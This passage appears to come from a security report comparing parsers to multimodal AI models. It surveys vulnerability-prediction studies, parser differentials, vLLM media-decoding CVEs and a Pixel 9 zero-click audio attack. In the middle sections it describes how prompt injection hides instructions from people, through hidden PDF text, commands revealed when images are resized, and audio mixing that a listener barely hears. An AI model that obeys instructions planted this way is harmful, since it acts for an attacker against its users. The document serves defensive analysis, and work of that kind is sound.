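In *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams found similarly weak relationships in Windows Vista, which had 66 publicly listed vulnerabilities in more than 40 million lines of code. The number of vulnerabilities in a component had a correlation of 0.292 with how often engineers had edited it, 0.281 with its length and 0.276 with its total complexity. About two-thirds of the components flagged by the most precise models were vulnerable, but even a model that combined all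 measures of this kind typically found only one in five of the vulnerable components. Models based on dependencies between components found substantially more of the vulnerable ones, but a smaller share of the components they flagged were vulnerable.

Ordinary bugs are also a poor guide to where vulnerabilities will be. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, by Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, traced 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, to the files where developers had fixed them. In five releases about a year apart, none of the 20 files with the most vulnerabilities per line was among the 20 with the most bugs per line. A model based on file size alone explained only 3% to 8% of the variation in which files became vulnerable. The best indicators were past security bugs and work on new features. New-feature work is relevant to added channels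 because support for another file format is a new feature, but it improved the predictions only slightly in most releases.

*Predicting Software Security Bugs Using Machine Learning and Quality Metrics* (Diouf, Toe and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer link between complexity and security bugs in open-source software. The study covered 338,442 source files and 7,685 security bugs from a public vulnerability database. Files that developers changed to fix a security bug had a median of 54 executable statements, compared with 16 for other files, and a median total complexity of 24, compared with 8. The best prediction model found 82% of the affected files, and 95% of the files it flagged were affected.

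One reason for the higher precision is that 9.8% of these files were affected, compared with under 1.4% in the 2011 study. But even at 1.4%, the same error rates would make about 71% of the flagged files true hits, so the base rate explains only part of the difference. The data can also include several versions of the same file, which may have made prediction easier. Diouf and colleagues say they found an association and did not show that complexity causes security bugs.

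### Size, change and attention

A long file is likely to contain more mistakes than a short one, even if every line is equally likely to contain one. Suppose a program has 800 files of 10 statements and 200 files of 100 statements, and one statement in 1,000 contains a flaw in both groups. The short files then have about 8 flaws in 8,000 statements, and the long files have about 20 in 20,000. The typical flawed file is therefore ten times as long as the typical file without flaws. Long files usually have more branches too, so size alone could produce the threefold differences in the 2026 study.

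A new decoder adds lines of code as well as entry points, and more lines mean more expected flaws even if the new code is no worse than the rest. The studies therefore support the claim that extra code adds risk, but they provide much less evidence that complex code is more dangerous than the same amount of simple code.

Frequent changes are another possible explanation, since each edit is a chance to introduce a mistake. In Firefox, the number of changes to a file met the 2011 team's target by itself in all 80 trials, which no single complexity measure did. Complexity could still be part of the cause if developers have to revise complicated code more often. Adjusting for the number of changes would then hide some of complexity's harm. Diouf and colleagues did not measure changes, so they can't separate the effect of complexity from that of frequent changes.

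Vulnerability counts also depend on how hard people look. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, so a flaw that nobody has reported doesn't have one. *Java vs. PHP*, by Walden, Doyle and colleagues, compared open-source web applications written in the two languages. The 14 PHP projects had 494 CVEs and the 11 Java projects had six.

The team then ran the same automated checker on all the projects and counted four kinds of flaw that it could detect in both languages. In the 2008 versions, the checker reported 3,318 flaws in the PHP code and 7,045 in the Java code. The Java projects were much larger, so PHP still had more flaws per thousand lines (2.36 compared with 0.63), but the ratio was less than 4 to 1. Popularity probably explains much of the gap between the two ratios. Twelve of the PHP applications were more popular than any of the Java ones, which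 gave researchers and attackers more reason to examine them. The checker also makes mistakes, but a project's popularity doesn't affect how thoroughly it is checked.

Vulnerability counts leave out flaws that nobody has reported. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) describes SigRed, a flaw in the Windows software that looks up internet addresses. It was 17 years old when researchers reported it in 2020, so a count made in 2019 would have missed it. A low count for an obscure media decoder may mean only that few people have tested it.

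### Why rich formats are hard to check

A more specific argument concerns parsers, the first code to handle data from an outsider. In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus, a founder of language-theoretic security, explains why complex parsers are vulnerable. He says other engineers design for known conditions, such as a certain wind speed for a bridge, while a parser has to withstand any input. It is safe only if the programmer can predict what it will do with every input.

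Language-theoretic security tries to make that prediction feasible. The designer of a format writes a grammar, a set of rules defining exactly which inputs are valid. The program checks the whole input against the grammar before doing anything else with it, and rejects any input that doesn't conform. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues contrast this with "shotgun parsing", in which programmers scatter checks throughout the code that uses the data. Such a program may act on part of a malformed file before detecting an error in the rest.

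Some formats are harder to check than others. A program can check the form of a date such as 2026-12-05 one character at a time, using a small, fixed amount of memory. Nested brackets are harder because the program has to track which ones are still open. Checking is harder still when one part of a file determines what a distant part may contain, as when a table gives the position of every object in the file. Some formats can even contain programs. TrueType fonts can include code that adjusts letter shapes, and one attack used this code to manipulate the operating system's memory.

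Momot and colleagues recommend that designers use formats no more complex than deterministic context-free grammars, which allow nesting but rule out most dependencies between distant parts. An algorithm can decide whether two of these grammars accept exactly the same inputs, but mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this for all context-free grammars. So if a format is complex enough, there is no general method for confirming that two parsers agree, although a developer may still be able to prove it for a particular pair.

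A flaw in Adobe Reader shows how a complex file format can lead to a vulnerability. BMP images can contain commands that move the position where the decoder writes the next pixel. Adobe's decoder did not check that the new position was still inside the image, so a malformed picture could make it write data elsewhere in memory. The programmer would not have needed this check if the format had simply listed the pixels in order.

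Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 CVEs that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that the better design and input handling they advocate would have prevented 35 of them, about three quarters. This estimate may be too high because they were assessing their own approach. They attributed none of the 47 to a format more complex than their recommended limit. The review is therefore good evidence that careless parsing causes vulnerabilities, but not that richer formats cause more of them.

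Daniel Wallach of DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a broader figure in a workshop talk, *Parsers* (2025). He said that hand-written parsers in the programming languages C and C++ are "(allegedly)" the source of 80% of CVEs. He hedges the number and his slides cite no study for it, so it is best to treat it as a rumour among experts.

Checking a file against a grammar also can't catch every dangerous file. In 2020, a picture made some Android phones restart endlessly when it was set as wallpaper. Ali and colleagues explain that the file was correctly formatted, but converting its colours produced a value the phone's code couldn't handle. Rewriting a parser in a memory-safe language prevents most errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory, but Bratus points out that the program can still act on data its programmer did not expect.

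### When two readers disagree

Checking a file doesn't help much if the program that checks it and the program that uses it interpret it differently. These mismatches, called parser differentials, can occur even in simple formats. JSON, a common way of storing data as text, does not define what should happen if the same field appears twice. If an invoice gives the amount as 50 and later as 5,000, the software that approves it might use the first number while the software that pays it uses the second.

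Android phones once had a serious flaw because the program that verified the signature on an app's package and the program that installed the app read the package differently. An attacker could get the phone to verify one set of contents and install another. Momot and colleagues report that the eventual repair included using the same parser for both jobs. Ali and colleagues describe a similar flaw in iPhones, which used at least four parsers for one text format. The parsers differed in which parts of a file they treated as comments, so an app could claim extra permissions in a passage that one parser skipped and another accepted.

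PDFs are especially prone to such disagreements. In the Shadow attack, which researchers reported in 2020, an attacker changes what a PDF displays after someone has digitally signed it. The next reader sees different content, but the PDF viewer still reports a valid signature.

DARPA's SafeDocs programme looked for the sources of these problems. According to Wallach, its researchers found more than 100 ambiguities in the 984-page PDF standard and more than 600 problems in leading PDF software. Some of the ambiguities let people hide information by creating objects that programs can interpret in more than one way. Others help malicious files escape detection. An ambiguity allows two programmers to follow the standard and still write parsers that disagree, though it is not itself a vulnerability.

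The programme submitted corrections to the standard and produced a public, machine-readable definition of every kind of object in a PDF. Its researchers also built tools that generate parsers from precise format definitions. Wallach reports that the latest of these parsers, including one for PDF, had processed billions of documents without a detected error. This is DARPA's account of its own programme, but it suggests that defining even a very complicated format precisely can make it much safer.

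### Similar programs, different counts

Programs that do similar work can have very different numbers of flaws, which suggests that the difficulty of the task alone doesn't determine the number. Walden and colleagues found enormous differences among web applications, even within one language. In 2008, the Java projects ranged from 0.04 to 5.96 flaws per thousand lines, or from 0.4 to about 60 in a program of 10,000 lines. If decoders vary anywhere near as much, one badly written decoder could add more risk than several good ones.

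Regular-expression engines are a closer comparison, because they are all parsers of a kind. A regular expression is a pattern for searching text, such as one that matches any date, and the engine interprets the pattern and runs the search. In *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines*, Çakar, Lee and Davis (2026) surveyed 22 engines and analysed 156 CVEs, 52% of which involved memory safety. Writing the engines in memory-safe languages would prevent most of those without making the patterns any simpler, so the number of vulnerabilities depends on how developers write an engine as well as on how complex its task is.

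Developers who need only simple searches can also avoid the risk that comes with advanced features by choosing a pattern-matching engine that leaves them out. Some engines support advanced patterns, such as one that requires a word to appear twice, but their search time for certain patterns can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Engines without those features can guarantee that search time grows only in proportion to the length.

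These counts also depend on how closely people have looked for vulnerabilities. Fuzzing automatically tests software with large numbers of unusual inputs. It works better on a parser when the inputs follow the format's grammar, because the parser doesn't reject them immediately. Only two of the 22 projects used this kind of fuzzing. When Çakar and colleagues applied it to PCRE, one of the most widely used engines, they found three new memory errors.

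In another comparison from Wallach's talk, a team from BAE and Purdue University searched for bugs in Open5GS, open-source software that runs the core of a 5G phone network. They examined the code for four protocols, which are sets of rules for exchanging messages.

| Protocol | Pages in the standard | Message types | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGAP | 469 | 120 | 3 |
| S1AP | 379 | 98 | 2 |
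| GTPv2 | 414 | 31 | 16 |
| PFCP | 389 | 25 | 21 |

*Bugs in the Open5GS code for four protocols, from Wallach.*

The two protocols with the most message types had the fewest bugs. They were also the only two for which the team lists schema files, which define the messages in machine-readable form. The 37 bugs in the other two came from missing checks, such as copying part of a message without checking its length. Four protocols in one program are too few to establish a rule, and the search method may have suited some better than others. But the results fit the view that a precise definition can matter more than the number of features.

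### How far a model resembles a parser

Like a parser, a multimodal model interprets untrusted input, and its interpretation can determine what a system does next. But the comparison holds only in part, because the complexity studies measured code that people wrote, not trained models. Although a larger parser would probably have more vulnerabilities, it doesn't follow that a model able to read more formats must have more too.

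It works well for cases where two readers interpret the same file differently. A person may see one version of a document while the model receives another, as with hidden text in a PDF or commands that appear only when software shrinks an image. A filter may also read a file differently from the model it protects. The fix that worked for Android would help here. The developer can give the filter exactly the text and resized images that the model will receive.

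That would not remove every disagreement, because two systems can interpret the same pixels differently. In NVIDIA's picture puzzles, the model interpreted a row of drawings as a command, although OCR would have found no words in it. Two parsers built from the same precise grammar should agree about every file, but no grammar defines what a drawing of a cat next to a document means.

Prompt injection also resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Walden and colleagues suggest that wider use of this method may explain why SQL injection flaws fell sharply in the PHP projects between 2006 and 2008. Language models have no equally reliable separation, because the user's request and outside material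 reach them in one sequence.

Language-theoretic security's central remedy is to reject invalid input, but this isn't available for models either, because a malicious instruction can be valid input. "Please send the payment to our new account" is a normal sentence in a supplier's email, whether the supplier or a thief wrote it. A misspelled or half-legible command may also work, because developers want models to understand imperfect documents. Momot and colleagues warn against parsers that quietly correct faulty input, but much of a model's usefulness comes from tolerating it.

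Developers can still apply a grammar to the model's output, as in the map-reduce design, where a model that has read an invoice can answer only "yes" or "no". But this checks only the form of the answer, so a valid answer may still be wrong.

Flaws are also harder to count in a model than in a parser. A parser flaw has a location in the code, and once a developer corrects it, the malformed file that exploited it normally stops working. A model's tendency to fail varies with the wording and the task. For example, changing one word of a printed instruction almost stopped GPT-4o from following it. The tens of thousands of successful attacks in the competition that Zou and colleagues described are therefore not a count of separate vulnerabilities. The success rate on a stated set of attacks is more informative, although it depends on who chose the attacks.

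The usual measures of complexity don't carry over to models either. The code that runs a neural network is much the same for a model with 7 billion parameters as for one with 72 billion, so its cyclomatic complexity is almost no help in predicting how the model will behave. The number of parameters is also an imperfect measure, because in Cheng and colleagues' tests the largest model in a family was not always the easiest to hijack.

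Adding a channel has a less predictable effect on a model's behaviour than on the code around it. Decoders are largely separate pieces of software, so each new one brings its own flaws, and repairing the image decoder doesn't change the audio decoder. But a model uses many of the same parameters for every channel, so training can change its behaviour on all of them at once. For example, Hong and colleagues' training method worked against commands in sound, images and video.

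Training can also make an existing channel more dangerous without adding any code, as it did when Zhang and colleagues trained models on harmless instructions in images. A developer who replaces an audio decoder can mainly retest audio files, but one who retrains the model has to retest every channel.

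## Security flaws in the software that decodes media for AI models

Before a model can interpret a picture or a recording, conventional code has to decode the file, and the research on parsers applies directly to that code. A flaw in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running AI models on servers, let an outsider take over a server by sending it a link to a malicious video. The attack happened while the server was still decoding the video into pixels, so the attacker didn't need to deceive the model.

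### From a video link to control of a server

A request to vLLM can contain a link to a video, which vLLM downloads and passes to OpenCV, a library for processing images and video. OpenCV relies on FFmpeg, a large collection of media decoders. FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an uncommon image format that can store video frames, could write more data than its reserved memory could hold, overwriting neighbouring memory. An attacker could use a carefully designed file to exploit this flaw and run commands on the server.

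Such attacks are easier for someone who knows where a program keeps its data in memory, so operating systems choose the locations at random. A second flaw weakened this protection. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message containing a memory address. According to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, a February 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the leaked address cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

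Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, a notice from a software company whose AI products include vLLM, gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10, since the attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an advisory in a public database of flaws in open-source software, states: "Deployments not serving a video model are not affected." Two companies could therefore have run the same version of vLLM with only the one that served a video model at risk, however well that model understood videos.

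Red Hat traces the vLLM flaw to CVE-2025-9951, a flaw in FFmpeg. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) described it on 9 September 2025, nearly five months before the vLLM entry appeared. By late October, Ubuntu had fixed one version of its operating system and decided not to fix three older ones because the change would have been too intrusive. Even an up-to-date Ubuntu server could have remained vulnerable if its operator enabled video, because vLLM decoded video through OpenCV, which came with its own copy of FFmpeg.

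Restricting the assistant's tools would not have contained this attack. An attacker who can run commands on the server doesn't need the assistant's tools to send mail, and may be able to read every user's requests and files as they pass through the machine.

### Protections that missed a route

vLLM's code for downloading media had a different weakness: a link from an outsider could make the server connect to internal machines. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) reported this in October 2025, and the developers responded with an option to list the websites from which vLLM may download media.

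An attacker could get around that restriction because of a parser differential. According to NVD's January 2026 entry for CVE-2026-24779, vLLM used two libraries to interpret web addresses, and they handled backslashes differently. A link could therefore appear to lead to a permitted website when vLLM checked it, but lead elsewhere when vLLM downloaded the file. The fix had the same problem. NVD's *CVE-2026-25960 Detail* describes another mismatch, between the parser that checked the address and the one inside the software that made the connection.

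In August 2026, the same kind of weakness appeared in vLLM's code for a single model, MiMoV2Omni, which handles text, images and sound together. The code included a separate loader for images and audio. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026), this loader bypassed the shared download code and all its restrictions. An attacker could use it to contact internal machines or read any file on the server that vLLM could read.

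Other protections also covered only some routes. A compressed audio file of a few kilobytes can expand to several gigabytes when decoded, so vLLM limited the length of decoded audio. However, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, a public list of vLLM's flaws, reports that the limit applied only when a user requested a transcription. Audio sent in a chat went to the same decoder without a limit. The fix for the error message that revealed memory addresses also missed some routes. If a server has three routes for each of four kinds of media, developers who add a protection route by route have to add it in 12 places.

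Adding a channel can also create a weakness in an existing one. vLLM uses special text strings to mark where an image belongs in a prompt. GitLab's list includes a flaw that let users crash part of the server by typing these strings without attaching an image. The counting formula doesn't account for such flaws because it assumes that adding a channel leaves existing ones unchanged.

Some of the flaws help an attacker hide a planted instruction without damaging the server. When vLLM converted multichannel audio to mono, it averaged the channels equally, whereas the international standard gives them different weights. The model could therefore receive speech that a person listening to the same file would barely hear. vLLM also mishandled transparency in some images, which could make a faint overlay clearly visible to the model.

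### What the advisories can and can't show

By late October 2026, GitLab's list had 37 entries for that year. Sixteen concerned code that fetches, decodes, stores or prepares images, audio or video.

| Year | All vLLM advisories | In media code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| 2026, to late October | 37 | 16 | 43% |

*Counts based on the descriptions in GitLab's list.*

Two more of the 2026 entries are borderline, and one flaw seems to appear twice, so the share for that year could reasonably be from 42% to 49%.

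These shares can't be converted into rates because the list provides no denominator, such as lines of code or the hours that researchers spent searching. If media code made up half of vLLM, 43% of the advisories would be slightly less than its share of the code. The increase since 2025 may mean that media code got worse, that there was more of it, or that more people examined it. Finding one flaw also encourages researchers to look for similar ones nearby, as the repeated problems with web addresses suggest.

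The count also gives every flaw the same weight. Nine of the 16 mainly let an attacker crash the server or exhaust its memory or processing time, and only one by itself lets the attacker run commands.

The list is incomplete, too. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for vllm in pypi* also had 37 entries for 2026 by late November, 16 of them about media code, but the two lists contain different flaws. The Ecosyste.ms list omits CVE-2026-22778, the most serious flaw. vuln.today's *Vllm*, which collects entries from several sources, listed 113 CVEs across all years by late October, about twice GitLab's total of 56.

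A server that accepts only text can have serious flaws too. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, with a small text-only model. Their tool sent valid requests and varied their timing and overlap. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the developers have confirmed 10. One mixed stored data from one user's request into another user's answer. Another let a single user's requests delay everyone else's by a factor of more than 1,000 before stopping them entirely. Removing media would have prevented none of these, because they came from how the server shares memory and processing time among users.

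### Mostly ordinary weaknesses

Larger studies of AI software have also found mainly familiar kinds of flaw. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, examined 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects and classed 81.5% as traditional flaws, such as missing access controls. The other 98 were specific to language models, and more than half of these involved careless handling of resources such as model files, prompt templates or datasets. The most common mistake was loading a model file in a way that let it run code. Programmers made the same mistake with other kinds of file long before language models existed, so the share of flaws that are new is smaller than 18.5%.

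*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) similarly found no new class of coding weakness specific to language-model systems in 295 security advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. The most common weakness was code injection, in which a program treats an outsider's input as code, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe loading of stored data followed with 22 each.

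This result partly reflects how people write advisories. They label each flaw with a category from a standard catalogue of coding weaknesses, which reveals little about the model's part in an attack. When Shifat and colleagues instead classified 100 of the advisories by the risks of AI applications, 18% involved prompt injection and 20% involved giving a model too much freedom to act. An attacker can therefore reach an ordinary coding flaw in a new way. For example, a planted instruction may get the model to write a malicious command, which a program then runs without checking.

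Neither study can show how much risk comes from media decoders. Wang and colleagues searched by the names of AI projects, and Shifat and colleagues searched for terms such as "llm" and "openai". Ubuntu's description of the FFmpeg flaw contains no such term, although attackers could use the flaw to take over an AI server. Searching advisories this way misses flaws in general-purpose decoders unless someone also reports them against an AI project.

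Vulnerability counts depend on where people look. Wang and colleagues got 348 of their 529 vulnerabilities from a single bug-bounty platform, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. They found 21 in nine model-serving projects, fewer than GitLab later listed for vLLM alone in ten months of 2026.

### A phone that decodes messages before anyone opens them

An AI feature can expose a device's existing decoders to attack. Google's Project Zero demonstrated this on a Pixel 9 phone in January 2026. Google Messages automatically transcribes incoming audio, so the phone decodes an attachment before its owner opens the message. Security researchers call an attack through this route a zero-click attack because it requires no action by the owner.

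The flaw was in the Dolby Unified Decoder, which most Android devices include to play film and television sound. Android phones can't record in its formats, so hardly anyone would send audio in those formats in a message. But the transcription software could use every decoder on the phone, so anyone who could send the phone an audio message could reach this one. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, transcription greatly reduced the effort needed to reach the decoder.

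The decoder miscalculated how much memory one part of a file needed, reserved too little and wrote past the end. The format's public specification set no limit on the size of that part, so programmers had to anticipate enormous values themselves. Android runs the decoder in a restricted process, so Project Zero needed a second flaw to take full control of the phone. It found one in a driver, which is software that operates hardware. Project Zero's account of the lessons from this work includes estimates of how long each stage took.

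| Stage | Decoder flaw | Driver flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | about 3 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Finding the flaw | under 2 days | under 1 day |
| Writing the attack | 8 person-weeks | 3 weeks |

*Time spent on the Pixel 9 attack, from Project Zero.*

Few attackers are as skilled as this team, which had mixed results with the other audio decoders it examined first. But much of its preparation went into building tools and studying the software, work it can reuse. The team estimates that a well-resourced attacker could find the flaws for such an attack in a matter of person-weeks.

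Patching took much longer. Project Zero reported the decoder flaw to Dolby on 26 June 2025. Samsung released the first Android patch 139 days later, on 12 November, and the Pixel patch followed 54 days after that. Project Zero had published the flaw in October under its usual disclosure policy, so Pixel owners spent 82 days with a publicly known vulnerability and no patch.

Several companies contributed to the delay. Pixel's developers told Project Zero that they didn't receive Dolby's fix until 8 October, 104 days after the report, and they then took another 89 days to deliver it. Dolby's notice suggested that an attacker would need other flaws as well. Project Zero disputes this because the decoder flaw was enough to run code inside the decoder's process. Android rated the flaw moderate because that process was restricted, while Samsung rated it critical. Android has since changed its rules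 to treat future flaws of this kind as critical.

Apple's devices contain the same decoder, but Project Zero has not managed to exploit the flaw on a Mac or an iPhone. Apple's version was compiled with an option that makes it check before writing to memory. If the decoder reserves 100 bytes and then tries to write a 101st, the check stops it. The miscalculation is still there, but an attacker can't use it to overwrite neighbouring memory.

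The attack did not depend on the quality of the transcription, because it happened before the speech recogniser received any sound. The risk came from letting strangers' files reach the decoder automatically. Project Zero points out that the same decoder is less dangerous in a smart TV that plays audio only from a few trusted services. Better speech recognition may still increase the risk indirectly, since companies are more likely to transcribe every message once the transcripts are good enough to be useful.

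### Reducing the exposure

Some serving software keeps unneeded channels closed by default. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*, a guide to the company's own program, explains that the program rejects all media unless the operator enables them at startup. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* describes a flaw that let users crash vLLM by sending malformed vectors in place of an image. Operators who couldn't update could close every channel except text, but according to the advisory, this defeats the purpose of running a multimodal model.

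Dropping rare formats is much less disruptive. Project Zero recommends that phones not use the Dolby decoder, or others seldom needed for messages, on files they open automatically. Users would lose almost nothing, since nearly all voice messages use a few common formats. The same advice applies to servers. Until version 0.32.0, vLLM chose a decoder based on an image file's contents, regardless of the type the sender had declared. According to vuln.today, this gave outsiders access to a decoder for EPS, an old format whose files are small programs for drawing a page. On a server with an outdated copy of that decoder, a malicious file could run commands, although the researchers demonstrated this only within vLLM's image loader, not through a complete request. Permitting only a short list of formats would have kept the file from reaching the decoder.

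Operators can also isolate decoders, so that an attacker who takes one over gains little. A decoder reads a file and returns pixels or sound, which rarely requires access to the internet, other users' data or the company's internal network. In its security guide, vLLM recommends an isolated network and the fewest possible privileges for every component. If the decoder shares a process with the rest of the server, though, an attacker who takes it over can reach everything that process can.

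Isolation also has to work as designed. The Pixel 9 lacked a restriction on the decoder's process that other Android devices had, and a flaw known since 2016 had disabled the random placement of the operating system's core in memory. Project Zero estimates that the first protection would have added at least a month to its work and the second about six weeks. Together they would have roughly doubled the 11 weeks the team spent writing the attack. Neither would have made the attack impossible, but the team says it might have given up on the driver flaw if the second protection had worked.

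Where rewriting a decoder in a memory-safe language would take too much work, a compiler can add some of the same protection, as the Apple example shows. Recent Pixel phones also have hardware that can detect many memory errors, but Google enables it only for users who choose a special protection mode.

Memory-safe languages would not prevent most of the flaws on GitLab's list. Of the 16 media entries for 2026, only the video flaw clearly involves writing outside reserved memory. The others include missing limits, inconsistent parsers and forgotten routes, which can occur in any programming language. For example, vuln.today lists several ways to crash a part of vLLM written in Rust, a memory-safe language. These crashes are possible because that part omitted checks that the older Python code performed.

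Known flaws also remain dangerous until operators install patches. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 AI services exposed to the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one publicly known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. Those vulnerabilities were not specific to media, but operators who enable images, sound and video have more libraries to keep up to date, including copies bundled inside other software.
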